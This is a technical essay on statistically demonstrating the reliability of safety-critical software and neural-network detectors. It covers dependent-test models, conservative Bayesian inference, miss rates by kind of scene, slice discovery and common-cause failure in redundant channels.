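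In an earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could yet validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. They recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour or per cycle had prompted that paper. Their conclusion does not extend to modest targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Testing can demonstrate a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, provided that the 30,000 failure-free results are independent.

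### The Klotz model

The Klotz model, which J. Klotz published in 1973, drops the assumption of independence. Salako and Zhao chose it because it is the simplest model they know that allows dependence between successive tests and includes independence as a special case. It has two parameters:

- x is the probability that any given test fails, which was p above.
- λ is the repeat-failure probability, which was f in the previous section. It has nothing to do with Bishop's average failure rate, for which the same letter is common.

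If λ is larger than x, failures cluster (positive dependence). If it is smaller, failures and successes alternate more often (negative dependence).

The chance of passing n tests takes three steps to derive.

1. Let a again be the probability of a failure after a success. Rearranging the previous section's formula for the overall failure probability gives a = (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x).
2. To pass all n tests, the system has to succeed on the first, with probability 1 − x, and then avoid a failure after each of n − 1 successes. The chance is (1 − x)(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹.
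3. If x is small, a is about (1 − λ)x, and the chance is approximately exp(−n(1 − λ)x).

Setting this equal to α gives n = −ln(α) ÷ [(1 − λ)x]. Dependence multiplies the number of tests needed by 1 ÷ (1 − λ), so n(1 − λ) acts as an effective sample size. The table uses 95 per cent confidence.

| λ | Average run of failures | Tests without failure needed to support x ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Upper limit for x after 30,000 tests without failure |
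|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 300,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 | Endless | No number is enough | 0.95 |

The factor 1 ÷ (1 − λ) is again the average length of a run of failures. If a system fails on one test in 10,000 and its failures come in runs of 100, a new run starts only about once in a million tests, so testers need three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A series of n tests without failures puts an upper limit of 3/n on how often runs start, whatever λ is. It limits the share of failed tests only if testers also know how long the runs are.

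At λ = 1, every result is the same as the first. A system with x just above 10⁻⁴ therefore passes any number of tests with a probability of about 0.9999, and tests after the first add no information.

The value of λ depends on whether we count frames or encounters. For the detector that missed 250 consecutive frames in each of four scenes, λ was 0.996 when counting frames, so a test for a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ per frame would need 7.5 million frames, 250 times as many as if misses were independent. When counting encounters, λ is the chance that the system misses the next encounter after missing one, perhaps because both happen on the same foggy night. This chance is usually much lower, which is another reason to count encounters.

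### Why the test cannot supply λ

Testers estimate λ from the results that follow failures, and a test without failures has no such results. The full formula for the probability of a series of results contains a factor of λ for every failure that follows a failure and one of 1 − λ for every success that follows a failure. With no failures, both factors disappear, and λ remains only as part of a.

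The same 30,000 successes therefore fit a system with x = 0.0001 and λ = 0 about as well as one with x = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, even though the second fails 100 times as often. Taking λ from an earlier version that failed is better than guessing, but the faults that remain in the new version may produce longer runs of failures than the faults its developers removed.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by choosing test cases independently. If a fixed classifier keeps no memory between encounters and each test encounter is drawn at random from real use, the results are independent even if consecutive encounters on the road are not. The rule of three then applies directly to x, even if all the failures involve one kind of object, because the test includes that kind as often, on average, as real use does.

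Developers, however, have to draw encounters from recordings because they cannot draw them from future operation. If the recordings come from 50 drives, a random selection of encounters still covers at most those 50 drives. Wrong labels can also hide misses, even in a well-drawn sample. If a developer labels the recordings with another neural network that overlooks the same low trailers as the detector, the labels show no trailer and the testers count no miss.

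### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who cannot measure λ may still have beliefs about it. Bayesian inference requires the assessor to express beliefs held before the test as a probability distribution, called a prior. But few people can justify a complete distribution over x and λ. An assessor may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 75 per cent sure that x is at most 10⁻⁵" but have no view on how to spread the other 25 per cent.

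Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statements that the assessor can defend. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. That confidence is a guaranteed minimum if the statements are right and the statistical model holds.

A simple case from the companion paper by Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, has independent tests and a target of 10⁻⁴. The worst prior puts the whole 75 per cent at exactly 10⁻⁵, the least favourable value that the statement allows, and the other 25 per cent just above 10⁻⁴, where a system that misses the target is most likely to pass. After 30,000 tests without failure:

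- For the good system, belief times the chance of passing is 0.75 × exp(−0.3) = 0.556.
- For the bad system, it is 0.25 × exp(−3) = 0.012.
- The lowest confidence in the target is 0.556 ÷ (0.556 + 0.012) = 98 per cent.

To include doubts about independence, the assessor also states how likely positive and negative dependence are. Salako and Zhao proved which prior is the worst given these probabilities. In that prior, systems with positive dependence miss the target and have λ = 1, so they pass the test almost regardless of its length. Systems with negative dependence meet the target and have λ = 0, which makes them slightly less likely to pass.

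### Confidence that rises and then falls

Salako and Zhao applied this to a nuclear protection system with a target of 10⁻⁴, the stricter of the two Sizewell B figures. They imagined three assessors, each with a complete prior for x but only partial beliefs about λ. All three priors are Beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1, and all have a mean of 10⁻⁴.

| Prior | Confidence before the test that x ≤ 10⁻⁴ |
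|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 60% |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% |

Each assessor allows a 5 per cent chance that the results are positively dependent and a 5 per cent chance that they are negatively dependent, and otherwise believes they are independent. For all three, the lowest confidence at first stays close to the confidence under independence. As successes accumulate, it grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero, while the confidence under independence approaches certainty. The two stay close longest for the assessor who began with 83 per cent.

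Applying their theorem to the middle prior gives these values:

| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Lowest confidence with the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 17% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 2% |

The guaranteed confidence peaks at about 22,000 tests, fewer than the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. An assessor who holds these beliefs can never guarantee more than 83 per cent confidence, however many tests the classifier passes.

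Confidence falls because the assessor expects even a good system to fail occasionally. A system with x = 5 × 10⁻⁵ meets the target with a factor of two to spare, but its chance of passing 100,000 tests is below 1 per cent. Averaged over the whole prior, the probability that the system meets the target and passes 100,000 tests is 0.091. The probability that it misses the target but passes because λ is 1 is 0.05, however long the test is. The lowest confidence is therefore 0.091 ÷ (0.091 + 0.05) = 65 per cent. After a million tests, the first probability drops to 0.0099.

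Uncertainty about negative dependence has almost no effect on these results. A system whose failures alternate with successes is unlikely to produce a long run of successes, so each further success makes negative dependence less plausible.

### How seriously to take the fall

Confidence falls all the way to zero only because the calculation allows λ = 1. If the assessor can rule out values of λ above 0.99, the same calculation for the middle prior gives a lowest confidence of 99.9 per cent after ten million tests, rather than 2 per cent. This is because a system that misses the target will then eventually fail if the test is long enough.

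But the cap makes little difference to tests of a realistic length. After 100,000 tests, the lowest confidence is 67 per cent with the cap and 65 per cent without it. After a million, it is 37 per cent with the cap and 17 per cent without it. Confidence still peaks and then falls, and recovers only after several million tests. An assessor who dismisses λ = 1 as unrealistic therefore still has to explain why λ could not be 0.99.

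λ = 1 is hard to believe for the classifier itself, because it means that one missed encounter would be followed by misses forever, but it is realistic for a test. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are all easy, a generator that never produces inputs from the failure region, and a check that accepts wrong answers. In each case the system could pass any number of tests and still fail in use, as could the detector whose labels omit the same trailers it misses.

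After a million successes, the assessor's stated beliefs are compatible with any confidence from 17 per cent to almost 100 per cent that the system meets its target. The upper end comes from a prior in which positive dependence affects only systems that meet the target, which those beliefs also allow. Because 17 per cent is only the lowest value, it does not mean that the system misses its target with a probability of 83 per cent. The assessor needs different evidence to narrow the range.

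A reviewer should therefore treat the fall as a reason to investigate the test before blaming the system. Investigating the test can raise confidence far more than running extra tests. For the middle prior, reducing the doubt about positive dependence from 5 to 0.5 per cent raises the lowest confidence after 100,000 tests from 65 to 95 per cent. Developers could, for example, have people relabel a random sample of the recordings, or run a deliberately weakened detector through the same test. If the weakened detector also passes, passing is no evidence that the original detector is good.

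The assessor still has to justify the 0.5 per cent, and the result is very sensitive to it. In the companion paper, Salako and Zhao calculated 99 per cent limits for x after 100,000 tests without failure. Their assessor had confidence that x was at most 10⁻⁵, rather than that the classifier was perfect. The limit was 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ under independence, but with a doubt of only 0.35 per cent about positive dependence it was 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

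### Perfect systems and tests with failures

The companion paper also extends the method to assessors who think the software may contain no faults, and to tests in which some failures occur.

If the software may be perfect, successes can no longer undermine confidence, because a perfect system passes a test of any length. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 70 per cent sure that a simple reactor protection system has no faults. As tests succeed, the lowest confidence rises towards a ceiling that depends on the doubt about positive dependence. With 5 per cent doubt, the ceiling is 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.05) = 93 per cent. Further testing cannot raise this ceiling, because a perfect system produces the same results as a test that never reveals failures.

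Assuming some chance that the software has no faults does not help with image classifiers. Salako and Zhao write that nobody can expect an automated vehicle's software to be free of faults, since it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. An assessor who gave a pedestrian detector a 70 per cent chance of never missing anyone would have trouble defending that number.

In the second extension, a few failures can, surprisingly, eventually give more confidence than none. Suppose a detector misses one encounter and then succeeds in many thousands more. If λ were 1, the failures would never have stopped, so the worst prior has to use a smaller value. A system that doesn't meet the target then becomes less and less likely to produce such a long series of successes. In the companion paper's example of an automated vehicle, the lowest confidence approaches certainty after isolated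 failures and after some consecutive ones, but falls towards zero if no failures occur.

Each additional failure, however, greatly increases the number of tests needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. Confidence does not always recover. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's doubt about positive dependence is at least as large as the confidence in a very reliable system, the lowest confidence is zero however many successes follow. The same happens after consecutive failures if the doubt about negative dependence is that large. An assessor should check whether the starting beliefs meet either condition before testing.

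The result gives developers no reason to hope for failures. An isolated failure is useful because it shows that the test can reveal a failure and that the system can recover from one. Developers can establish that the test reveals failures by running it on a weakened detector, without waiting for the real one to fail.

### Limits of the model

Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence makes almost no difference in some of their cases, and they advise assessors to work out the effect case by case. They also list several shortcomings of the Klotz model, some of which matter a great deal for classifiers.

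The model uses one value of λ for all demands and for the whole period of operation. It therefore doesn't cover software updates, which may add or remove faults and so change both x and λ. It also doesn't cover slow or periodic changes, such as bad weather that is more common at certain times of year or along certain flight paths. A detector that fails in low winter sun may pass every test between April and September, and no value of λ, which relates each encounter to the next, describes that pattern well.

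In the Klotz model, the chance of the next failure also depends only on the last result. For the compiler GCC, however, the chance of failure was very different after three successes in a row than after three failures in a row. Salako and Zhao suggest that assessors who doubt the Klotz model repeat the analysis with a more general one and see whether the confidence changes. But each generalisation adds parameters, and a test without failures gives no more information about them than about λ.

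The model also treats all failures as equally serious, so a sign that the detector confirms half a second late counts the same as one it never confirms. It assumes that every run of failures has the same chance of ending at each step, so one λ cannot describe a detector that loses most objects for a single frame but never recognises a low trailer. The short runs would dominate any estimate of λ from an earlier version of the detector, and a test sized for them would be too short to find the failures on trailers.

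## Separate rates for kinds of scene and object

If a detector never recognises low trailers, its overall miss probability depends largely on how many low trailers it meets. Developers can make this visible by giving each kind of encounter its own miss probability and adding up the contributions:

m = Σ sₖ × mₖ, with the sum taken over all kinds k.

- sₖ is the share of encounters that are of kind k.
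- mₖ is the probability that the system misses an encounter of that kind.

The formula holds as long as every encounter belongs to exactly one kind, with no assumption about independence. If missed encounters cause harm more often for some kinds than for others, each term also needs its own d, as in the earlier example of day and night.

In the following invented example, one encounter in a thousand is with something unusual:

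| Kind | Share | Miss probability | Contribution to m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Unusual | 0.001 | 0.09 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| **All** | **1** | | **1.0 × 10⁻⁴** |

Nine in ten missed encounters are unusual, so perfecting the detector on ordinary encounters would lower m by only a tenth. If the operator moves the system to a region where unusual encounters are twice as common, m rises to 0.998 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.002 × 0.09 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, nearly double the original rate, even though the classifier is the same.

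### Random tests and chosen tests

A random test of 30,000 encounters contains about 30 unusual ones. On average, the detector will miss 2.7 of those and 0.3 of the ordinary ones, so it has a 5 per cent chance of missing none and passing. Testers who suspect the weakness can find it with far fewer encounters. If they pick 32 unusual ones, the chance that the detector recognises them all is 0.91³² = 0.049, so they have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the weakness.

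Passing the small test would prove much less than passing the large one, however. It would limit the miss probability for unusual encounters to 3/32, or about 0.09, and give no information about ordinary ones. To combine results for several kinds, suppose that the detector misses nothing in nₖ independent encounters of each kind. The limit for m then follows in three steps:

1. The chance of a test without misses is about exp(−Σ nₖmₖ).
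2. At 95 per cent confidence, testers can rule out every combination of miss probabilities for which Σ nₖmₖ is greater than 3.
3. Among the remaining combinations, m is largest if all the misses fall on the kind with the largest ratio of share to test encounters. The limit is therefore 3 × sₖ ÷ nₖ for that kind.

With 29,970 ordinary and 30 unusual encounters, the upper limit on the miss rate is 10⁻⁴, the same as the rule of three gives for the whole test. In the region where unusual encounters are twice as common, the limit is 3 × 0.002 ÷ 30 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. Testing 30 more unusual encounters without a miss would lower it to 10⁻⁴ again, whereas a new random test there would take another 30,000 encounters.

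The shortcut works only if the miss probability for each kind is the same in both regions. If "unusual" mostly means farm machinery in one region and building-site machinery in the other, the old results do not apply to the new region. The 30 extra encounters must also be independent, so 30 recordings of the same excavator would count as one.

Some developers calculate a separate limit for each kind and add the results, which is needlessly strict. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds with 3,000 encounters each. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each limit needs 99.5 per cent confidence, so each is 5.3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.0018. Their weighted sum is also 0.0018, which is 18 times the limit from the combined calculation.

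### An early test of reweighting

In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) tried this kind of transfer on a simulated robot. A small neural network moved the robot towards a goal while an obstacle crossed its path. Three numbers described each scenario: the obstacle's speed, its start time, and the distance to the goal.

In 100,000 random scenarios, the robot hit the obstacle in 5.47 per cent and failed to reach its goal in time in another 4.18 per cent. The failures lay in two bands at the edges of the input space. Collisions happened only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, out of a maximum of 50. The robot ran out of time only when the obstacle moved at 0.8 inches per second or less, out of a maximum of 10.

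O'Brien and colleagues divided the input space into 1,000 cells, measured the failure rates in each, and weighted them by how often each cell would occur in four new sets of conditions. The predicted rates were within 2 percentage points of the rates they then observed in 100,000 further simulations of each set. By a rough calculation, collisions should rise to about 13.7 per cent if all goals are between 30 and 50 inches away, because distant goals are then 2.5 times as common as in the original test, and should fall to zero if all goals are within 30 inches.

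Knowing where the failures occurred also suggested a fix. When the experimenters capped the goal distance passed to the network at just under 38 inches, collisions fell to 0.007 per cent. The robot reached its original goal more often too, because it now waited for the obstacle to pass.

An error of 2 percentage points is acceptable when the failure rate is 13.7 per cent, but it is 200 times a target of 10⁻⁴. The robot's task was also unusually easy to divide into cells, because three numbers almost completely determined the outcome. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a description such as "a tree in the rain" fits many different pictures, and leave perception to later work.

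### Choosing the kinds

For an image classifier, developers have to choose the dimensions themselves. Some properties make a set of kinds more useful in a safety case:

- Somebody can measure each kind's share in real use.
- People can assign an encounter to its kind without looking at the classifier's output. Otherwise, a trailer that the detector missed may end up in the statistics as an empty road.
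- Miss probabilities differ more between kinds than within them.
- The test contains enough encounters of each kind.

The last two properties conflict. Nine yes-or-no attributes, such as night, rain and dark clothing, define 2⁹ = 512 kinds. A test of 30,000 encounters then has only 59 per kind on average, and even without misses the upper limit on the miss probability for a typical kind is about 5 per cent. Developers can merge kinds if they have no reason to expect their miss probabilities to differ, but they should keep a kind separate if its share is likely to change or if a miss would be especially harmful.

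Harm depends on the traffic situation as well as on the object. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that moves at random between eight states: fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. Most of the transition frequencies come from recordings of human drivers. Each time the car enters a braking state, its perception system may briefly overlook the hazard, which may leave too little time to avoid an accident.

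Popov and colleagues first let perception fail in only one of the four braking states at a time, always with the same probability. At more than 15 metres per second, where the model counts every accident as serious, failures between intersections led to more accidents than failures at intersections. At lower speeds, failures at intersections led to more. This is probably partly because some situations occur more often than others. The recordings contain 2,870 changes from fast driving without braking to fast braking between intersections, but only 2 at intersections. They conclude that a developer with these results should first improve perception for fast driving on open road.

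When perception could fail in all four braking states with a probability of 10⁻³, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 10⁻³. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, it was about ten times lower. Reducing one failure rate had less effect when accidents had several possible causes. In another set of calculations, where perception failed with a probability of 10⁻⁴, a tenfold reduction in the failure rate of the software that decides how the car responds cut the probability of a serious accident only threefold, from 0.018 to 0.006.

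These probabilities are useful for comparing situations but not for predicting accidents, because Popov and colleagues could not measure how often an overlooked hazard leads to an accident and tried different values instead. Their model also uses one failure probability for all hazards within a state, but a detector that recognises cars and misses low trailers would need at least two.

### Finding weaknesses that nobody listed

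A list of kinds written before the test will probably miss some of the classifier's weaknesses. Slice discovery methods look for these weaknesses by searching the test results for slices, which are subsets of the data such as "pedestrians in dark clothing at night". A useful slice has a high error rate and can be described by people. Without the second requirement, a search could return the set of all errors, which has a 100% error rate but doesn't help explain them.

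*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from attributes that safety experts have chosen, such as age, clothing colour and how much of a person is hidden. CLIP, a neural network that matches pictures with text, labels each picture for the attributes that the dataset does not already record. A search program then examines slices of the data defined by one attribute or a pair, and ranks them by error rate and size.

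CLIP's labels are often wrong, which makes weaknesses look smaller than they are. Suppose that 80 per cent of the pedestrians labelled "dark clothing" really wear dark clothing, and that 90 per cent of the others really do not. The detector misses 10 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. If a is the true miss rate for dark clothing and b the true rate for other clothing, then

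0.8a + 0.2b = 0.10 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.03.

The solution is a = 0.12 and b = 0.02, so dark clothing makes a miss six times as likely, compared with about three times when estimated from the labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues use the same correction and estimate the accuracy of the labels from 60 manually checked pictures per attribute.

The correction assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, but the experiments showed that this is not always true. A dark, blurred picture can easily confuse both. Gannamaneni and colleagues used this simpler correction because an exact one would have required much more manual work.

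The first test of the method used a classifier that should recognise a person in each of 202,599 portraits of celebrities. The dataset's reliable labels made it possible to check which slices really were the weakest. The classifier was wrong on 5.6 per cent of the portraits, mostly because it gave another label, such as "artifact". The method's seven top-ranked slices all involved hats, and they included the six weakest according to the reliable labels.

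The weakest slice was women wearing hats, where the classifier was wrong 69 per cent of the time. They made up 1.5 per cent of the portraits and about 18 per cent of the errors. CLIP's labels alone gave an estimated error rate of 38 per cent for this slice, and the correction raised it to 61 per cent. But for people with hats and no beard, the corrected estimate was 69 per cent when the true rate was 51. The method is therefore good at ranking slices, but a safety case needs better values for mₖ, based on encounters labelled by people.

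Gannamaneni and colleagues then looked for missed pedestrians in the results of three published networks. For Faster R-CNN, tested on the driving dataset BDD100k, the weakest of the top five slices contained 14 per cent of the pedestrians. Its estimated miss rate was 22 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent overall, so it would account for more than half of all misses. For SETR, tested on the street scenes of Cityscapes, the weakest slice contained 9 per cent of the pedestrians and had an estimated miss rate of 10.5 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent overall. Hidden body parts, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in both sets of slices. For the third network, tested on railway scenes, age was the main weakness.

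These rates are per pedestrian per picture, so they are not estimates of mₖ for an encounter. Gannamaneni and colleagues also excluded pedestrians who appear small in the picture, because neither CLIP nor people can label them reliably and because size would otherwise have dominated the results. A braking system may well need to recognise pedestrians who are far enough away to look that small.

The search can find only combinations of attributes that somebody has listed, which is its greatest limitation. DebugAgent, another system from 2025, builds on a method in which a language model assigns the attributes, so it depends less on the experts' list. Older methods use no attributes. They group pictures that a neural network represents similarly and look for groups with many errors. One of these methods, Spotlight, found a group of 4,050 portraits with an error rate of 92 per cent. But Spotlight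 provides no descriptions, and Gannamaneni and colleagues could not tell from sample pictures what the group had in common. Another, DOMINO, put 64 per cent of all missed people into a single group, which is too broad to guide a repair.

Developers who search many slices will also find apparent weaknesses that are due to chance. Suppose they examine 162 separate slices with 100 encounters each, and the true miss probability is 5 per cent for all of them. There is then an even chance that at least one slice shows an observed miss rate of 12 per cent or more. Developers should therefore test any slice found by searching on new encounters before they include it in the sum.

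### Dividing the input space into cells

The kinds can also be much smaller than anything that people would name. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The probability that the classifier is wrong about a random input is again a weighted sum, with each cell's share of the operational profile as its weight. Dong and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

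1. They measure how far apart inputs with different labels are in the available data, and make the cells slightly smaller than that.
2. They estimate each cell's share of real use by smoothing the distribution of the data.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. They add up the products of share and error rate, and calculate an upper limit from the uncertainty of both.

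Their simplest examples have only two input variables. The first has 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

| Dataset | Error rate on test data | Average over cells, unweighted | Average weighted by use | Upper limit (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |

In the first example, the unweighted average underestimates the failure rate. Weighting raises the estimate because the classifier makes most of its errors near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs are common.

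But the error rate on test data is higher than the upper limit in every row, and almost ten times as high for the sparse data. If the data represent real use, as Dong and colleagues assume, the test error estimates the same probability directly. They attribute the difference to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the label. The treatment of cells that contain no data may also contribute. The correct label for such a cell is unknown, so the method treats the classifier's most common answer to random inputs from the cell as correct. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the method estimates an error rate of zero. It could therefore miss the failures that cluster most strongly.

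The upper limits are also extremely close to the estimates because Dong and colleagues assume that the uncertainties of all cells are independent, so most of them cancel out. If 62,500 cells contribute equally and each contribution is uncertain by 50 per cent, the total is uncertain by only 0.2 per cent (50 ÷ √62,500). But if all the contributions are wrong for the same reason, such as an operational profile that contains too little night driving, the total is uncertain by 50 per cent. A reviewer who has rejected independence between frames should not accept it between neighbouring cells without evidence.

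Pictures have far too many pixels for the input space to be divided completely into cells. For two standard sets of small pictures, Dong and colleagues therefore compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested only a random sample of cells around existing pictures. This makes the calculation feasible but leaves out regions without data, so a kind of object missing from the data contributes nothing to the sum.

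### Kinds that never appeared in the test

A sum over known kinds needs one more term for everything else:

m = Σ sₖ × mₖ + s₀.

Here s₀ is the share of encounters that involve kinds absent from the test. Adding it in full cautiously assumes that the system misses all of them. The classifier may recognise some of these kinds because they resemble ones in the test, but no test result supports a lower figure. A random test that the system passes as a whole doesn't need this term, because the rule of three already covers misses of every kind.

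The rule of three also applies to the share of any one kind named in advance. If a kind is absent from N independent encounters, it could still make up as much as 3/N of all encounters, at 95 per cent confidence. With N = 30,000, that is 10⁻⁴, enough to use up the whole allowance in the first example.

But many rare kinds can together be far more common than 3/N. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual object, each making up one in a million encounters. Each kind is a hundred times rarer than 3/N, yet together they make up 1 per cent of all encounters, and the test will contain only about 300 of the 10,000 kinds.

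The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the total share of the missing kinds. It uses the number of kinds that appeared exactly once:

1. A kind with share s is absent from the test with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. The expected total share of absent kinds is therefore Σ s(1 − s)ᴺ.
2. The same kind appears exactly once with probability Ns(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹. The expected number of kinds that appear once, divided by N, is therefore Σ s(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹.
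3. For a large test, the two sums are almost equal, so s₀ is approximately the number of kinds seen once, divided by N.

In the example with 10,000 rare kinds, about 291 should appear exactly once. The estimate is 291 ÷ 30,000 = 0.0097, which is also the true expected share of the missing kinds. If a test of the same size contains only 12 kinds seen once, s₀ is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is still four times the allowance of 10⁻⁴.

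This is an estimate, not an upper limit. It is zero if no kind appeared exactly once, even though a kind with a share of 10⁻⁴ would still have had a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in the test. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide objects. If they count every colour of trailer as a new kind, they will see many kinds only once, but if they put everything odd into one "other" class, they may see no kind only once.

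Clustered encounters make the estimate too low. Suppose 12 rare kinds each appear in only one drive, but the test car circles the block and passes the same object of each kind three times. None of the 12 kinds counts as seen exactly once, so the estimate falls from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to zero. Testers can avoid this by counting repeated encounters with the same object as one.

### The coupon collector's test

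A group at the University of Bremen and the Technical University of Denmark has proposed deriving the kinds from the network itself. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply this to the freight-train detector. They treat the network as a chain of smooth mathematical functions. Two pictures that it classifies as obstacles belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without the network's output changing along the way.

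The test draws pictures of obstacles at random from a large database until every class has appeared at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to complete a set of collectable cards. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫ [1 − Π(1 − exp(−pᵢx))] dx, with the integral from zero to infinity and the product over all classes.

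With 100 equally likely classes, it takes about 519 draws on average to see every class at least once, and about 760 to have a 95 per cent chance of doing so. It takes longer if the classes are not equally likely, because the last one to appear is usually one of the rarest.

To look for unknown obstacles, Gleirscher and colleagues add an imaginary class for a kind of obstacle that the network does not recognise. The testers assume a probability for this class, calculate how many draws would probably include every class at least once, and continue the test for that many draws. If no such obstacle turns up, they conclude with the chosen confidence that the network's classes are complete.

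Gleirscher and colleagues present this as more promising than counting misses in a random sample, which takes too many pictures when the error probability is small. But including the imaginary class makes the required sample large again. If its probability is 10⁻⁴, the number of draws needed for a 95 per cent chance of a complete set rises from 760 to about 30,000, the same number the rule of three gives. The 100 known classes have practically no effect on this number, because they will all have appeared long before then.

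The known classes also contain no misses, because by definition they consist of pictures that the network classifies as obstacles. Finding a picture from every known class therefore gives no direct information about the miss probability, which depends on how many pictures fit no class. Counting those pictures is the same as counting misses in an ordinary random test.

The classes may still be useful for checking how thoroughly a test exercises the network. This is the main argument of Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer technical report that develops the test further and adds an upper confidence limit. They say that knowledge of the network's internal structure is essential for showing that the tests have covered its neurons and the connections between its layers. If the test cases kept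 falling into only a few classes, that would be a warning that the database lacks variety, even if the network made no mistakes.

Both the coupon collector's test and the rule of three need independent samples that represent real use. Gleirscher and colleagues assume a large database of obstacles on railway tracks and a way to select pictures from it so that their kinds are independent. But random selection cannot find a kind of obstacle that is missing from the database. If the database contains 30,000 pictures of only 300 obstacles, a kind that makes up 1 per cent of real encounters still has a 5 per cent chance of being missing.

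The test can find unknown obstacles only if they are in the database. Staged recordings are unlikely to contain them, since the people who put objects on the track choose objects they have thought of. Recordings from normal operation are more likely to include them. A thousand trains, still with drivers on board, could record 30,000 encounters in 15 days if each had two a day. But if those days were in July, the database would contain no obstacles covered in snow.

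## Redundant channels and common-cause failure

A miss probability of 10⁻⁶ per encounter is out of reach for most tests, and perhaps for any single classifier. Designers therefore add redundancy. They build two channels, each with its own sensor and program, and let the machine act if either channel detects the object. If each channel misses 1 per cent of encounters and the misses are independent, both miss the same encounter with probability

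0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01 per cent. The multiplication also shortens the test. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a miss support the 1 per cent for each channel, while a direct test of the combined figure takes 30,000. The price is more false alarms, because a mistake by either channel can now stop the machine.

The saving disappears if both channels tend to miss the same encounters. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when redundant channels fail for the same reason, such as a low sun that blinds both cameras or training data that contains no low trailers.

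### Two channels with correlated misses

With misses scored as 1 and detections as 0, as for the design effect, the covariance of two channels that each miss with probability p is P(both miss) − p². The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the variance, p(1 − p), so

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Here ρ compares two channels on the same encounter, whereas the ρ used earlier for clustering compared frames from the same scene. For p = 0.01 the formula gives:

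| Correlation ρ | Both channels miss | Multiple of the independent result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.0060 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 100 |

At ρ = 0.6, the pair misses about 0.6 per cent of encounters. Dividing the formula by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the chance that one channel misses an encounter that the other has missed. This is 0.604, so the second channel catches only about four in ten of the encounters that the first one misses.

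A correlation between channels has little effect only if it is much smaller than p. When ρ = p, the joint miss probability is about twice what it would be if the channels were independent. If each channel misses one encounter in 100,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint misses about 1,000 times as likely as under independence.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers usually describe the same dependence with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that come from causes shared with the other channels. A channel then fails from a shared cause with probability βp and from a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)p, so

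P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both channels fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. The correlation formula gives 0.00109 for ρ = 0.1. When p is small, β and ρ are nearly equal.

The two approaches differ when there are more than two channels. The correlation between pairs does not determine how often three channels fail together, whereas the beta factor model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. With β = 0.1, adding a third channel lowers the probability that all channels fail together only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the shared cause disables the third channel too.

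For hardware, the standard IEC 61508 has a checklist covering factors such as separation, diversity and maintenance, which gives a β of roughly 1 to 10 per cent for sensors. Those values are for random failures of physical equipment, so they are not evidence about two neural networks trained on the same images. If a safety case uses them for such networks, its most important number is unsupported.

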